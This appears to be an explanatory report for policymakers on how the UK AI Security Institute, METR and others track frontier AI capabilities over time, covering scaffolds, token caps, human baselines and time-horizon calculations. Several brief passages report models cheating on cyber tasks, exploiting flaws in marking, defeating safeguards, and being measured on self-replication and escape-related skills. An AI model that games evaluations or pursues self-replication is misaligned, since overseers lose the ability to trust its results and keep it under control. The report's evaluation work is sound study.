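# Government trend-tracking of frontier AI capabilities for policymakers

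## What trend-tracking is and how it differs from pass-fail testing

Trend-tracking of frontier AI means running comparable tests on successive models, over months and years, to measure how fast their abilities change. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given date. Government institutes and independent research groups do this work and publish part of it for ministers, officials and legislators, whose rules may take effect after the technology has changed. Many of the same organisations also help with pass-fail tests, in which evaluators compare one model's result with a set threshold and a developer or regulator then decides how to treat that model. The two are easy to confuse because they use much the same tasks and software.

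### What happens in a capability evaluation

Most of the models in question are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own, including computer code. In a capability evaluation, evaluators give a model tasks and score the results to measure what it can do. Some evaluations resemble a written exam. For the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2025, models answered two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry. In other evaluations, a model may have to find a weakness in a piece of software or attempt a multi-step attack on a simulated computer network, called a cyber range.

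A task suite is a fixed set of such tasks on which evaluators run many models. A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so evaluators repeat each task, and AISI normally does so ten times. A model that succeeds in three attempts out of ten scores 0.3 on that task, and its overall score is the average across tasks. AISI calculates the margin of error by dividing the standard deviation of the task scores by the square root of the number of tasks. A suite with few tasks therefore has a wide margin of error, however often evaluators repeat each task.

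A model's percentage score is hard to interpret without a human baseline, which measures how well or how fast people with stated expertise do the same tasks. On AISI's questions, people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, so a model that scores 50% in biology does better than the specialists, even though 50% may look low. Other baselines record time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the independent evaluator METR, describes paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do METR's tasks as quickly as they can. They start without background knowledge of the project, much as a new hire would, and METR thinks its figures probably overstate the time an expert would need in an ordinary job. When METR has no reliable timings, it sometimes uses experts' estimates.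 AISI's figures for the length of its cyber tasks are also estimates.

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, evaluators put it inside a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step as an agent: the model writes a command, the scaffold carries the command out on a computer and returns the result, and the model decides what to try next. This continues until the model finishes or exhausts its token budget, the limit on how much text it may read and write during the task. (Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model processes.)

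The scaffold and the budget can both change a score while the model stays the same. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, which raised the model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens the original needed. Evaluators call this work of getting a model's best performance on a test "elicitation". How much of it they should do depends on how they plan to use the result.

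### Who tracks the trend

AISI is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. By the end of 2025, it had tested more than 30 frontier systems.

METR is an American non-profit that studies what AI agents can do on a computer and whether their developers might lose control of them. In 2025 it introduced the time horizon, which measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long a human expert needs to do them.

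The *International AI Safety Report* surveys existing research for policymakers and has no testing programme of its own. Governments asked for it at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations.

Epoch AI is a research non-profit that collects data on AI, including the computing power used in training and the amount invested. Its *Making sense of AI* says the group also tracks capabilities over time and regularly evaluates new models itself.

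These four bodies are connected. AISI helps fund METR, uses METR's method to estimate how fast cyber ability grows, and supplies part of the secretariat for Bengio's report. Epoch AI has had contracts with the UK science department and with large AI companies such as Google, according to its *support us* page. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses free tokens from them. When two of these bodies report a similar pace, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, though these ties don't make the measurements wrong.

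### One model against a threshold, many models over time

AI companies now regularly use pass-fail tests to manage risk. METR prototyped an approach in which developers tie their safeguards to measured capability, and many developers have since adopted similar policies. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such policies in 2025. The tests usually measure a dangerous ability, so a model passes by scoring below the threshold.

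Pass-fail testing can lead to added safeguards rather than a ban. In 2025, several developers tested their new models and could not rule out that they would help novices make biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards. AISI contributes to this kind of work by testing individual models before and after release and assessing them against the companies' own risk thresholds, but it does not decide whether models are released. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

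The serious mistake in a pass-fail test is to miss an ability the model has. If evaluators use a clumsy scaffold and the model scores just under the threshold, somebody else may build a better scaffold a month after release, and the model could then pass it. So evaluators have to try hard to bring out the model's full ability. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes cyber tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off.

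A hypothetical example shows what a pass-fail verdict leaves out. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that scores 50% or more on a suite of cyber tasks, and it releases three models six months apart.

| Model (invented) | Months since model A | Score | Verdict at a 50% threshold | Gain on previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10% | Pass | – |
| B | 6 | 25% | Pass | 15 points |
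| C | 12 | 45% | Pass | 20 points |

The three verdicts are identical, but the scores, plotted by date, form a trend series that rises 35 points in a year. If model D comes six months after C and the average pace holds, it should score about 62%. This warning is available before D exists, while there is still time to prepare the safeguards.

That warning depends on how precise the scores are and whether the pace of improvement holds. If each score has a standard error of 4 points, the yearly gain has a standard error of about 5.7 points (the square root of 4² + 4²), and two standard errors either side give a rate of roughly 24 to 46 points a year. The forecast for D is less certain because it adds half of that uncertain gain to C's uncertain score. Its standard error is about 6.3 points, which gives a range of about 50% to 75%, with the threshold at the very bottom. This range accounts only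 for measurement error, not for a change of pace, which three models are far too few to rule out. C's pass is also uncertain, since a score of 45% with a standard error of 4 points is compatible with a true score slightly above 50%.

Suppose the evaluators had given only model C an improved scaffold worth 10 points, about what AISI gained in its experiment. That would be right for the pass-fail decision, because 45% is closer to what a determined user could get out of the model, but it would distort the trend. On the old scaffold, C would have scored 35%. The gains would then have been 15 points followed by 10, and progress would appear to slow down, whereas in the table it speeds up. A pass-fail test needs the strongest elicitation the evaluators can manage, while a trend series needs the same conditions for every model, or at least a way to correct for changes.

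It is debatable which parts of a test should stay the same. METR keeps the tasks and procedure fixed but lets the scaffold software vary, choosing a suitable scaffold for each new model on a small practice set before running the full suite. That seems reasonable, since a scaffold from 2023 might handicap a model from 2026, but some of the measured progress may then come from better scaffolds.

AISI acknowledges in its trends report that it may underestimate models' maximum capabilities, partly because it does not always build a special scaffold or allow as much computing as a model could use. This would be a serious defect in a pass-fail test, but it matters less in a trend series if the shortfall is about the same for every model, because the trend line is then too low but its slope hardly changes. If newer models gain more from extra scaffolding and computing than older ones did, the slope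 will also be too shallow.

A suite is saturated when models succeed at nearly all its tasks. If two later models in the invented series scored 97% and 98%, the suite would still settle the pass-fail question, since both are far above 50%. But it would show almost nothing about the speed of progress, because it has no tasks hard enough to show whether the newer model is slightly better or several times better. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper in which METR introduced the time horizon, gives this as a reason for a new measure, since benchmarks are saturating ever faster and a saturated benchmark cannot compare models of very different ability. METR has since had the same problem with its own suite. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,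 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A suite that is too hard also hides the speed of progress, because while every model scores zero, each one passes and nobody can see how quickly the models are approaching the threshold.

Trend-tracking and pass-fail testing call for different publications. AISI's trends report leaves out the names of models and companies, and its trend lines follow the best result so far. A legislator who wants to know how fast capabilities are advancing doesn't need the names. A pass-fail result has to name the model, because someone has to act on that particular model.

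### What a legislator needs from a trend

AISI had mostly kept its results within government and shared them with AI companies. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that it went public because its tests had revealed an extraordinary pace of development and the public needed data to navigate it. The trends report is for readers who have no particular model to approve. It says that policymakers, industry leaders and the public need to understand that pace, and it aims to "promote a shared understanding among governments, industry, and the public". The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) adds that ministers will use the findings to inform policy decisions.

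Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed. A pass-fail test does not help much with this because it can show that a model released this month lacks some ability, but not when later models might have it. Laws take longer than a month to pass, stay in force for years, and rest on assumptions about what AI can and cannot do, so legislators need to know how long those assumptions will hold.

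A rate makes it possible to at least attempt an answer. In another invented case, a bill sets light rules for AI agents on the assumption that no agent can finish a full day's professional work, say eight hours, without supervision. The best agents at the time of drafting manage one-hour tasks, so reaching eight hours takes three doublings. If the length doubles every eight months, the assumption holds for two years; if it doubles every four months, it holds for one. Suppose the bill needs 18 months to pass and come into force. At the slower rate, the assumption stays true for six months after the law takes effect. At the faster rate, it becomes false six months before the law takes effect, though every pass-fail test at the time of drafting would have supported it.

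That difference is realistic. In its trends report, AISI estimated that the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks was roughly eight months at most. By May 2026, it wrote that the length had been doubling every few months and that the doubling had sped up.

The government does not extrapolate this far. Its press release, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presents the report as data for decision makers in the UK and across the world, but says that the report makes no policy recommendations and is neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risk. AISI also tells readers not to treat the report as a forecast, but hopes it will help them understand where capabilities "might be heading". Those two statements are in some tension. A doubling time describes models that already exist, so legislators can use it to estimate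 how long a law has before it is out of date only if they assume that the pace will continue. AISI's position is that the trends are not guaranteed to continue but that governments must take seriously the possibility that they will, which leaves legislators to make the extrapolation and take responsibility for it.

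## Building a test series that stays comparable

Extrapolating a trend assumes that the first and last points on the chart measure the same thing. This is hard to ensure over several years because models change, scaffolds improve and evaluators get better at their job. AISI's December 2025 trends report is a good case to study because it describes its methods and their weaknesses alongside the results, and in 2026 the institute tested whether one of its own choices had distorted a trend.

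### What AISI put into the charts

The report draws on tests AISI had run since November 2023 and covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. Most of the charts show abilities in cyber security, chemistry and biology, and long software tasks, as well as skills that would help a model escape human control. Others show companies' safeguards on their models and the effects of AI on people, such as political persuasion and emotional dependence.

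Some tasks are question sets or "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a system to find a short hidden piece of text. Software can mark both kinds automatically. In long-form tasks, a model writes something like a laboratory protocol (the step-by-step instructions for an experiment), and other language models grade it on a ten-point scale. In agent tasks, the model works on its own in a simulated environment. AISI can rerun all of these tasks unchanged on each new model, which makes them suitable for a trend series.

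Studies with human volunteers are harder to repeat. In one, people with no scientific background wrote protocols for a difficult biology experiment, some using frontier models and some using only the internet. The odds of writing a workable protocol were 4.7 times higher in the AI group (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the AI group had. The task is closer to real use than any question set, but the study has no earlier or later result to compare it with.

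AISI wrote the biology and chemistry questions itself and keeps them private. It also withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Secrecy also helps keep results comparable, because a later model could be trained on a published question and repeat the memorized answer. But outsiders cannot check whether the tasks are as hard as they are labelled.

Each line on the charts tracks the best result so far, so it rises only when a new model beats the record. A small, cheap model released later does not lower it, and AISI can show progress without ranking the developers.

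A line of this kind can never fall, however, so lucky results stay in it and unlucky ones disappear. If five equally able models each have an independent random error of 4 points, the best score will be, on average, nearly 5 points above their true level. With ten models, it will be about 6 points above. A series can therefore rise just because evaluators test more models. AISI's main gains all exceed 35 points, which is far too much for luck to explain, but luck alone could explain a step of 3 or 4 points.

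### Reading the measures

These are the main capability results with their dates, which the headline figures often lose when people quote them.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% (2025) |
| Success on software tasks longer than an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | 42% (mid-2025) |
| Score on biology questions, relative to experts | 40% below (2022) | 60% above (2025) |
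| Success on 11 self-replication tasks | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |

AISI sorts cyber tasks into four difficulty tiers by the experience a person would need to complete them. Its glossary defines an apprentice as someone with one to three years in the profession, although its list of milestones puts the level at under one year. An expert has at least ten years. Separate tiers keep a chart informative for longer, because scores on the harder tiers can still rise after models have mastered the easy ones.

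The amount of experience a person needs to do a task is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. In 2025, a model completed expert-level tasks for the first time, while the best models still failed about half of the apprentice-level ones.

How much a success rate rises also depends on which tasks the evaluators chose. The rate rises slowly when nearly every task is too hard for the models, quickly when many tasks are within reach, and slowly again when few remain unsolved. On a harder or easier set, the same models might have gained 10 points over the same period instead of nearly 40. So the rise from 10% to 50% shows clear progress, but not that models became five times as capable.

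The software measure is easier to picture because it is based on hours of work. In under two years, the best models went from almost never finishing tasks that experts estimate take longer than an hour to finishing about two in five. But the category has no upper limit, so a set made up mostly of 70-minute tasks would give a very different figure from one full of day-long projects. The figure is comparable over time only if the mix of task lengths stays the same.

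Scores relative to experts need more care. The PhD-level specialists scored 38% on the biology questions, so a model that is "60% better" scores 1.6 times 38%, or about 61%. The models of 2022, at 40% below the experts, scored about 23%, so the gain over three years is about 38 percentage points. Readers can easily take "60% better than PhD-level experts" to mean that a model does a biologist's job 60% better, which the questions do not measure.

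Such a ratio also has a ceiling, which falls as the experts' score rises. A perfect score in biology would be 163% better than the experts' score. In chemistry, where the experts scored 48%, it would be 108% better. AISI also set questions about photographs of laboratory work. On one of those sets the experts scored 64%, so a perfect score would be only 56% better, a smaller margin than that of the biology model that missed two-fifths of the marks.

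In the report's most striking comparison, the best model is "almost 90%" better than experts at solving problems in the lab. The experts scored 44% on that problem set, so the best model scored about 83%. Scores can't rise much further, so the trend line will have to flatten even if the models' real ability keeps improving.

Any error in the human baseline also affects the ratio. If a better-chosen group of biologists had scored 42% instead of 38%, the same model answers would have scored 45% higher than the experts. Legislators are less likely to be misled if they see both raw scores, the model's and the experts', with the date of each.

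The self-replication tasks test whether a model could copy itself onto other computers. They cover separate steps, such as obtaining computing power and keeping access to it. The charted average uses 11 of the 20 tests in AISI's full set. Models did best at the early steps and struggled with the later ones. The average doesn't show this difference, which matters because real self-replication would require every step to work in sequence. For example, a model with an independent 60% chance of completing each of four steps would complete all four about 13% of the time. AISI adds that the tasks are simplified and that success in them does not guarantee success in a real setting.

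An expert tester needed 10 minutes to defeat the safeguards of one leading model and over 7 hours to defeat those of another released six months later, but a comparison of two models cannot establish a trend.

### What has to stay the same

Small changes in method can have large effects on results, as AISI noted when it tested AI agents jointly with institutes from other countries. The set of tasks is the obvious thing to hold constant, because progress is uneven across tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Dropping or replacing a few tasks can therefore change the measured gain even when the models are the same.

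Grading also has to stay constant. AISI uses language models to grade open-ended answers and is still working on how to validate these graders. Switching to a more generous grader would make every later model look better. This is fairly easy to correct if evaluators have kept the old answers, because they can regrade them with the new grader and measure how much the scores change.

Rules about repeated attempts can affect scores as much as a new generation of models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from two companies on five public benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly. This raised average success by 6 to 17 percentage points over the first submission. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines, the gain was 25 points when the models were told whether each answer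 was right and 9 points when they were not. Two evaluators testing the same model on the same questions could therefore publish very different scores if their rules on attempts differ.

Models sometimes fail tests for reasons that have little to do with ability. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports refusals and faulty tool use in a review of 6,390 test-run transcripts. A model that refuses a cyber task scores zero, the same as one that tries and fails. If developers train newer models to refuse more often, a series that doesn't account for refusals will understate how fast ability is growing. False successes make models look more capable than they are. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models AISI checked had cheated on cyber tasks.

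AISI plots each model at its original release date, but for some models released before 2025 it tested a later version. Companies often improve a model after release, so some early points on the charts may be too high for their dates, which would make the slope too shallow. AISI acknowledges that it may be underestimating the pace of progress for this reason. Updates can make a substantial difference. In 2026, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a cyber range that no model had completed before.

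The scaffold is harder to deal with because evaluators have good reasons to improve it. In the experiment that raised one leading model's cyber score by nearly 10 percentage points, AISI rewrote the model's standing instructions, improved the tool it used to run commands, and reorganised the agent for longer tasks. The old and new scaffolds had the same limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

The improved scaffold needed only about one-eighth as many tokens as the original one to reach a 25% success rate, so an evaluator who upgrades the scaffold but keeps the token budget fixed still gives later models a large advantage.

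One way round this is to publish two lines, as AISI did for SWE-bench, a public benchmark of real software repairs. The lower line shows the strongest model with a minimal scaffold and is the better guide to progress in the models themselves. The upper line shows the best agent that anyone outside AISI had built at the time, which is the better guide to what a well-equipped user could achieve.

The gap between them was widest in late 2024, when AISI put the better scaffolds' advantage at almost 40%, and it has since narrowed. Newer models may need less help, the benchmark may be close to saturation, or the scaffolds may not have caught up with the latest models. AISI could not tell which.

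### What a fixed token cap does to the trend

For its cyber series, AISI chose comparability over maximum performance. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains that every model gets a simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI acknowledges that this understates what models can do. It allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, and finds that performance would probably keep improving with more.

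The cap makes models comparable, and without it the newest ones succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them. The cap is therefore partly a way to keep an ageing set of tasks difficult, and the resulting time horizon depends on the size of the cap as well as on the model.

The cap distorts the growth rate only if it holds some models back more than others. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published evidence that a low cap does this. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how they reran part of their private test sets with much higher caps, 50 million tokens in AISI's case. Older and newer models both did substantially better, but the newer ones, from November 2025, gained more. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

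Success rose by about the same number of points each time the token budget doubled, so a simple example can show how a cap can hide growth. In this invented case, an older model gains 2 points per doubling and a newer one gains 5. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens takes about 4.3 doublings.

| Model (invented) | Score at 2.5 million tokens | Score at 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 20% | 29% |
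| Newer | 30% | 52% |
| Progress between them | 10 points | 23 points |

Both columns compare the models fairly, in that the two models in each column have the same budget. The columns still suggest very different rates of progress, because the newer model is better partly at using a long attempt, and the low cap leaves little room for that improvement to show.

AISI then measured the effect on its own cyber series. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. At that rate, a quantity that doubled every eight months under the low cap would double every five. The higher cap changed the level even more, raising the best models' horizon (here, the length of task they complete 80% of the time) from roughly 2 hours to 14.

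The 60% figure is also uncertain. In May 2026 the longest task in the suite took an expert 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more, so a 14-hour estimate probably lies beyond anything the models attempted. The direction is easier to trust because it has a plausible mechanism. AISI found, across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, that the longer a task takes a person, the more tokens a model needs, even in the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, where newer models would outperform older ones.

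The size of the problem depends heavily on the subject. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, compared the budgets that evaluators normally use with much larger ones. Averaged over six models, the gains were:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
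| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The mathematics result is based on only 12 problems and varies widely between models, but it is consistent with the cyber tests: as the budget grew, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference to any model's results, so a low cap would not harm a trend series there.

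Tokens matter for software too. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small because evaluators already allow a lot of tokens, and most of the benefit comes before the usual limit. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on these benchmarks by about 25%. An evaluator who applied the cyber series' cap of 2.5 million tokens to software would probably lose much of that benefit.

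METR (2026) offers a sensible rule for such cases. Evaluators can report the plain score at a reasonable budget if extra spending hardly changes it, but if the score changes a lot, the measure has to account for spending. By that rule, a single capped figure is adequate for medical questions but not for cyber tasks. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets across a wide range, which would give a policymaker a trend line for each budget.

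Cost is a weak objection, at least for short tasks. In AISI's tests with Irregular, attempts at the 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. At that average, ten attempts at each of 71 tasks, the number in the cyber set that McFadyen and colleagues used, would cost about $7,100 per model. A government institute can afford that for a figure that ministers rely on, though longer tasks and larger token budgets would cost more.

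Falling prices also weaken the case for keeping the same token cap for years. As tokens get cheaper, a budget of 2.5 million becomes less representative of what an attacker or a business would actually spend. A cap fixed in money would let the number of tokens grow, but some of the measured progress would then come from cheaper computing. A token cap comes closer to measuring the models alone, while a money cap comes closer to showing what people will be able to do with AI at a given cost, which is usually what a legislator wants to know.

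Abandoning the capped series would be a mistake, because a new series with a higher limit would start with no history. Evaluators can connect the two series by running several older models under both limits, as long as those models are still available. AISI now tests frontier models at several token budgets. It is also trying to find the smallest informative budget by checking whether more tokens would let a model solve harder tasks.

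### The series since December 2025

AISI wrote in the trends report that it aimed to publish regular editions, but nearly a year later there was no sign of a second. AISI's blog posts up to late October 2026 did not announce one, and the banner on *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), posted on 1 December, still linked to the first. By then, the newest models in the first edition's charts were more than a year old.

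AISI has published many separate studies in the meantime, but they use different settings, and nearly all the new trend figures are about cyber security.

| Date | New measurement | Can it extend the 2025 charts? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Cyber success with up to 50 million tokens | Not directly, because the budget is much larger |
| May 2026 | Length of cyber tasks, with two new models well above the earlier trend | The growth rate can, the lengths cannot |
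| Summer 2026 | The same cyber trend at two token budgets | Yes, as a correction to the growth rate |
| July 2026 | Lag of open-weight models on cyber tasks, 4 to 7 months | Only loosely, because the 2025 estimate used other organisations' tests |
| December 2026 | Two models solve a new, harder cyber range | No, because the range is new |

The same blog posts contain no new figures for the biology and chemistry questions, the hour-long software tasks or the self-replication tasks. A legislator who quotes the trends report on any of these at the end of 2026 is describing models from October 2025 or earlier. The 42% success rate on the hour-long software tasks is a fair account of mid-2025, but it is probably far too low for today because the rate had been rising so fast.

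The later studies also name their models, but the trends report does not, so outsiders cannot match a named result to a point on the old charts. Combining the figures anyway can be very misleading. In the trends report, AISI estimated that by mid-2025 the best models could complete cyber tasks more than an hour long. In May 2026, AISI put the figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, at 16 minutes.

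The first figure is for tasks that a model completes half the time, and the second is for tasks it completes 80% of the time, which are naturally shorter, so the difference does not mean that models got worse. The 2025 chart also relied on experts' estimates of task length, while by May 2026 AISI had timed people on more than a third of the tasks. Changing the threshold affected the estimated doubling time less than it affected the task lengths. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months at either success rate.

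## Computing a task time horizon

AISI's figures for the length of cyber tasks at 50% and 80% success are time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task that evaluators predict it will complete at a stated success rate. Length is measured by the time a human expert needs to do the task.

The measure works because models fail more often as tasks get longer. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reports that early-2025 models almost always succeeded at tasks that take people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time at tasks that take more than about four hours. METR attributes this to agents having more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step. The time a task takes people can therefore serve as a rough scale of its difficulty. On this scale, the original paper gives GPT-2, from 2019, a horizon of two seconds and OpenAI's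 o3, from 2025, a horizon of 110 minutes.

### Collecting and timing the tasks

METR takes its tasks from three collections. One consists of single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another, HCAST, has software tasks of between a minute and 30 hours, and RE-Bench has research problems in machine learning, all rated at eight hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives these examples:

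| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the one file of computer commands from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster by rewriting it for a graphics chip |

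Without the tasks that take only a few seconds, every model from before 2023 would score close to zero and the series would have no early points.

A long task has to be one connected piece of work. METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system is a more typical long task, since each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

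METR bases a task's length only on the times of professionals who succeed at it. For the original suite, it collected more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times by multiplying them together and taking the square root for two people, the cube root for three, and so on. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. One very slow person affects the geometric mean less than the ordinary average, which is useful when most tasks have only a few timings.

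Dropping the failed attempts is harder to justify. On HCAST and RE-Bench, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. Many of those who failed would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded, so the recorded lengths may be too short. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for the failures raises models' horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly changes how fast the horizons grow.

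### Running the models

Each model then attempts each task several times, about eight in the original study and six now. METR records every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human level. On HCAST, this is the score the human testers were aiming for, and on RE-Bench, it is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

Reviewers also look for attempts in which the model scored well by exploiting a flaw in the marking, rescore those attempts, and check that the token budget was large enough. The whole process usually takes a week or two, and METR does not evaluate every important model.

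### From success rates to hours

METR now has a success rate for each task and a length for each task, and it fits an S-shaped curve to them, separately for each model. If p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes, the curve is:

log(p/(1−p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

The fraction p/(1−p) is the odds of success, so an 80% chance means odds of 4. The logarithm on the left is natural. On the right, log₂(t) is the number of times one minute must double to reach the task's length, so it is 0 for a one-minute task and 3 for an eight-minute task. α is therefore the model's log odds of success on a one-minute task, and β is how much the log odds fall each time the task length doubles. A computer finds the α and β that best fit the model's successes and failures. METR gives less weight to tasks from larger families of similar tasks, so a task from a family of four counts half as much as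 a task with no similar ones in the suite.

At a 50% chance of success, the odds are 1 and their natural logarithm is 0, so α = β·log₂(t) and the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80%, the odds are 4, so the horizon is 2^((α − ln 4)/β), where ln 4 is about 1.386.

Suppose a model has α = 4 and β = 0.6. Its 50% horizon is 2^(4/0.6), or 2^6.67, which is about 102 minutes. Its 80% horizon is 2^(2.614/0.6), or 2^4.36, which is about 20 minutes. The same curve predicts these success rates:

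| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 4 minutes | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 84% |
| 1 hour | 61% |
| 4 hours | 32% |
| 8 hours | 21% |

This model fails 40% of one-hour tasks and completes 20% of eight-hour tasks. A newspaper would probably report that it can do tasks of an hour and 42 minutes, which is no more accurate than reporting either of those rates.

The invented numbers are close to real ones. METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes an 80% horizon of 25 minutes from METR's report on the model. A curve through those two points has an α of about 4.0 and a β of about 0.56. The ratio between the two horizons depends only on β. In METR's original study, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

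Which of the two horizons matters depends on the consequences of failure. A programmer who can test the result and throw away bad attempts may find a model that succeeds half the time very useful. A benefits office that acts on the output unchecked needs a success rate far above 80%. On the example curve, the 99% horizon would be about 30 seconds, but that is an extrapolation, and METR does not publish horizons at 99%. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks and almost no faulty ones, since no model can reach 99% on a suite in which 2% of the tasks are impossible. A legislator therefore can't use the published horizons to determine when people can safely stop checking a model's work.

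### The long tasks in version 1.1

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a task suite that added 73 tasks to the previous version, removed 15 and revised 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, evaluation software that AISI developed. On the old tasks, the move changed most estimates only modestly, although GPT-4o's horizon fell from about nine minutes to six.

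METR increased the number of tasks that take humans eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, to better measure the newest models. But it has measured human times for only 5 of those 31 tasks and relies on estimates for the other 26.

In a research note that March, METR (2026) compared estimated and measured times for tasks that had both. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task labelled as eight hours could take two hours or 32. The errors don't cancel out, because METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks with the longest labels, which inflates the 50% horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

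Changing the suite also changed the horizons of models that had not themselves changed:

| Model | Horizon on the old suite (minutes) | Horizon on version 1.1 (minutes) | Confidence interval on version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6 to 7.5 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

GPT-5's well-known time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes was measured on the old task suite. On the new suite, its horizon is more than three and a half hours, so comparing it with a later model requires figures from the same version. The new suite also lowers GPT-4's horizon while raising GPT-5's, which makes growth look faster.

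The intervals are still wide, but narrower than before. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit was 4.4 times the central estimate on the old suite and is 2.3 times on the new one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Kinniment and colleagues have since added much longer tasks.

### How much the curve itself matters

As a suite nears saturation, few results help locate where a model's curve crosses 50%, so the estimate depends more on the shape METR assumes for the curve. The March note shows this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the longest at the time.

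Even strong models occasionally fail trivial tasks. METR's curve gives such failures almost no probability, so a handful of them flattens the whole curve and moves the point where it reaches 50% to a longer task length. When METR replaced the results for all tasks under 15 minutes with successes, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours.

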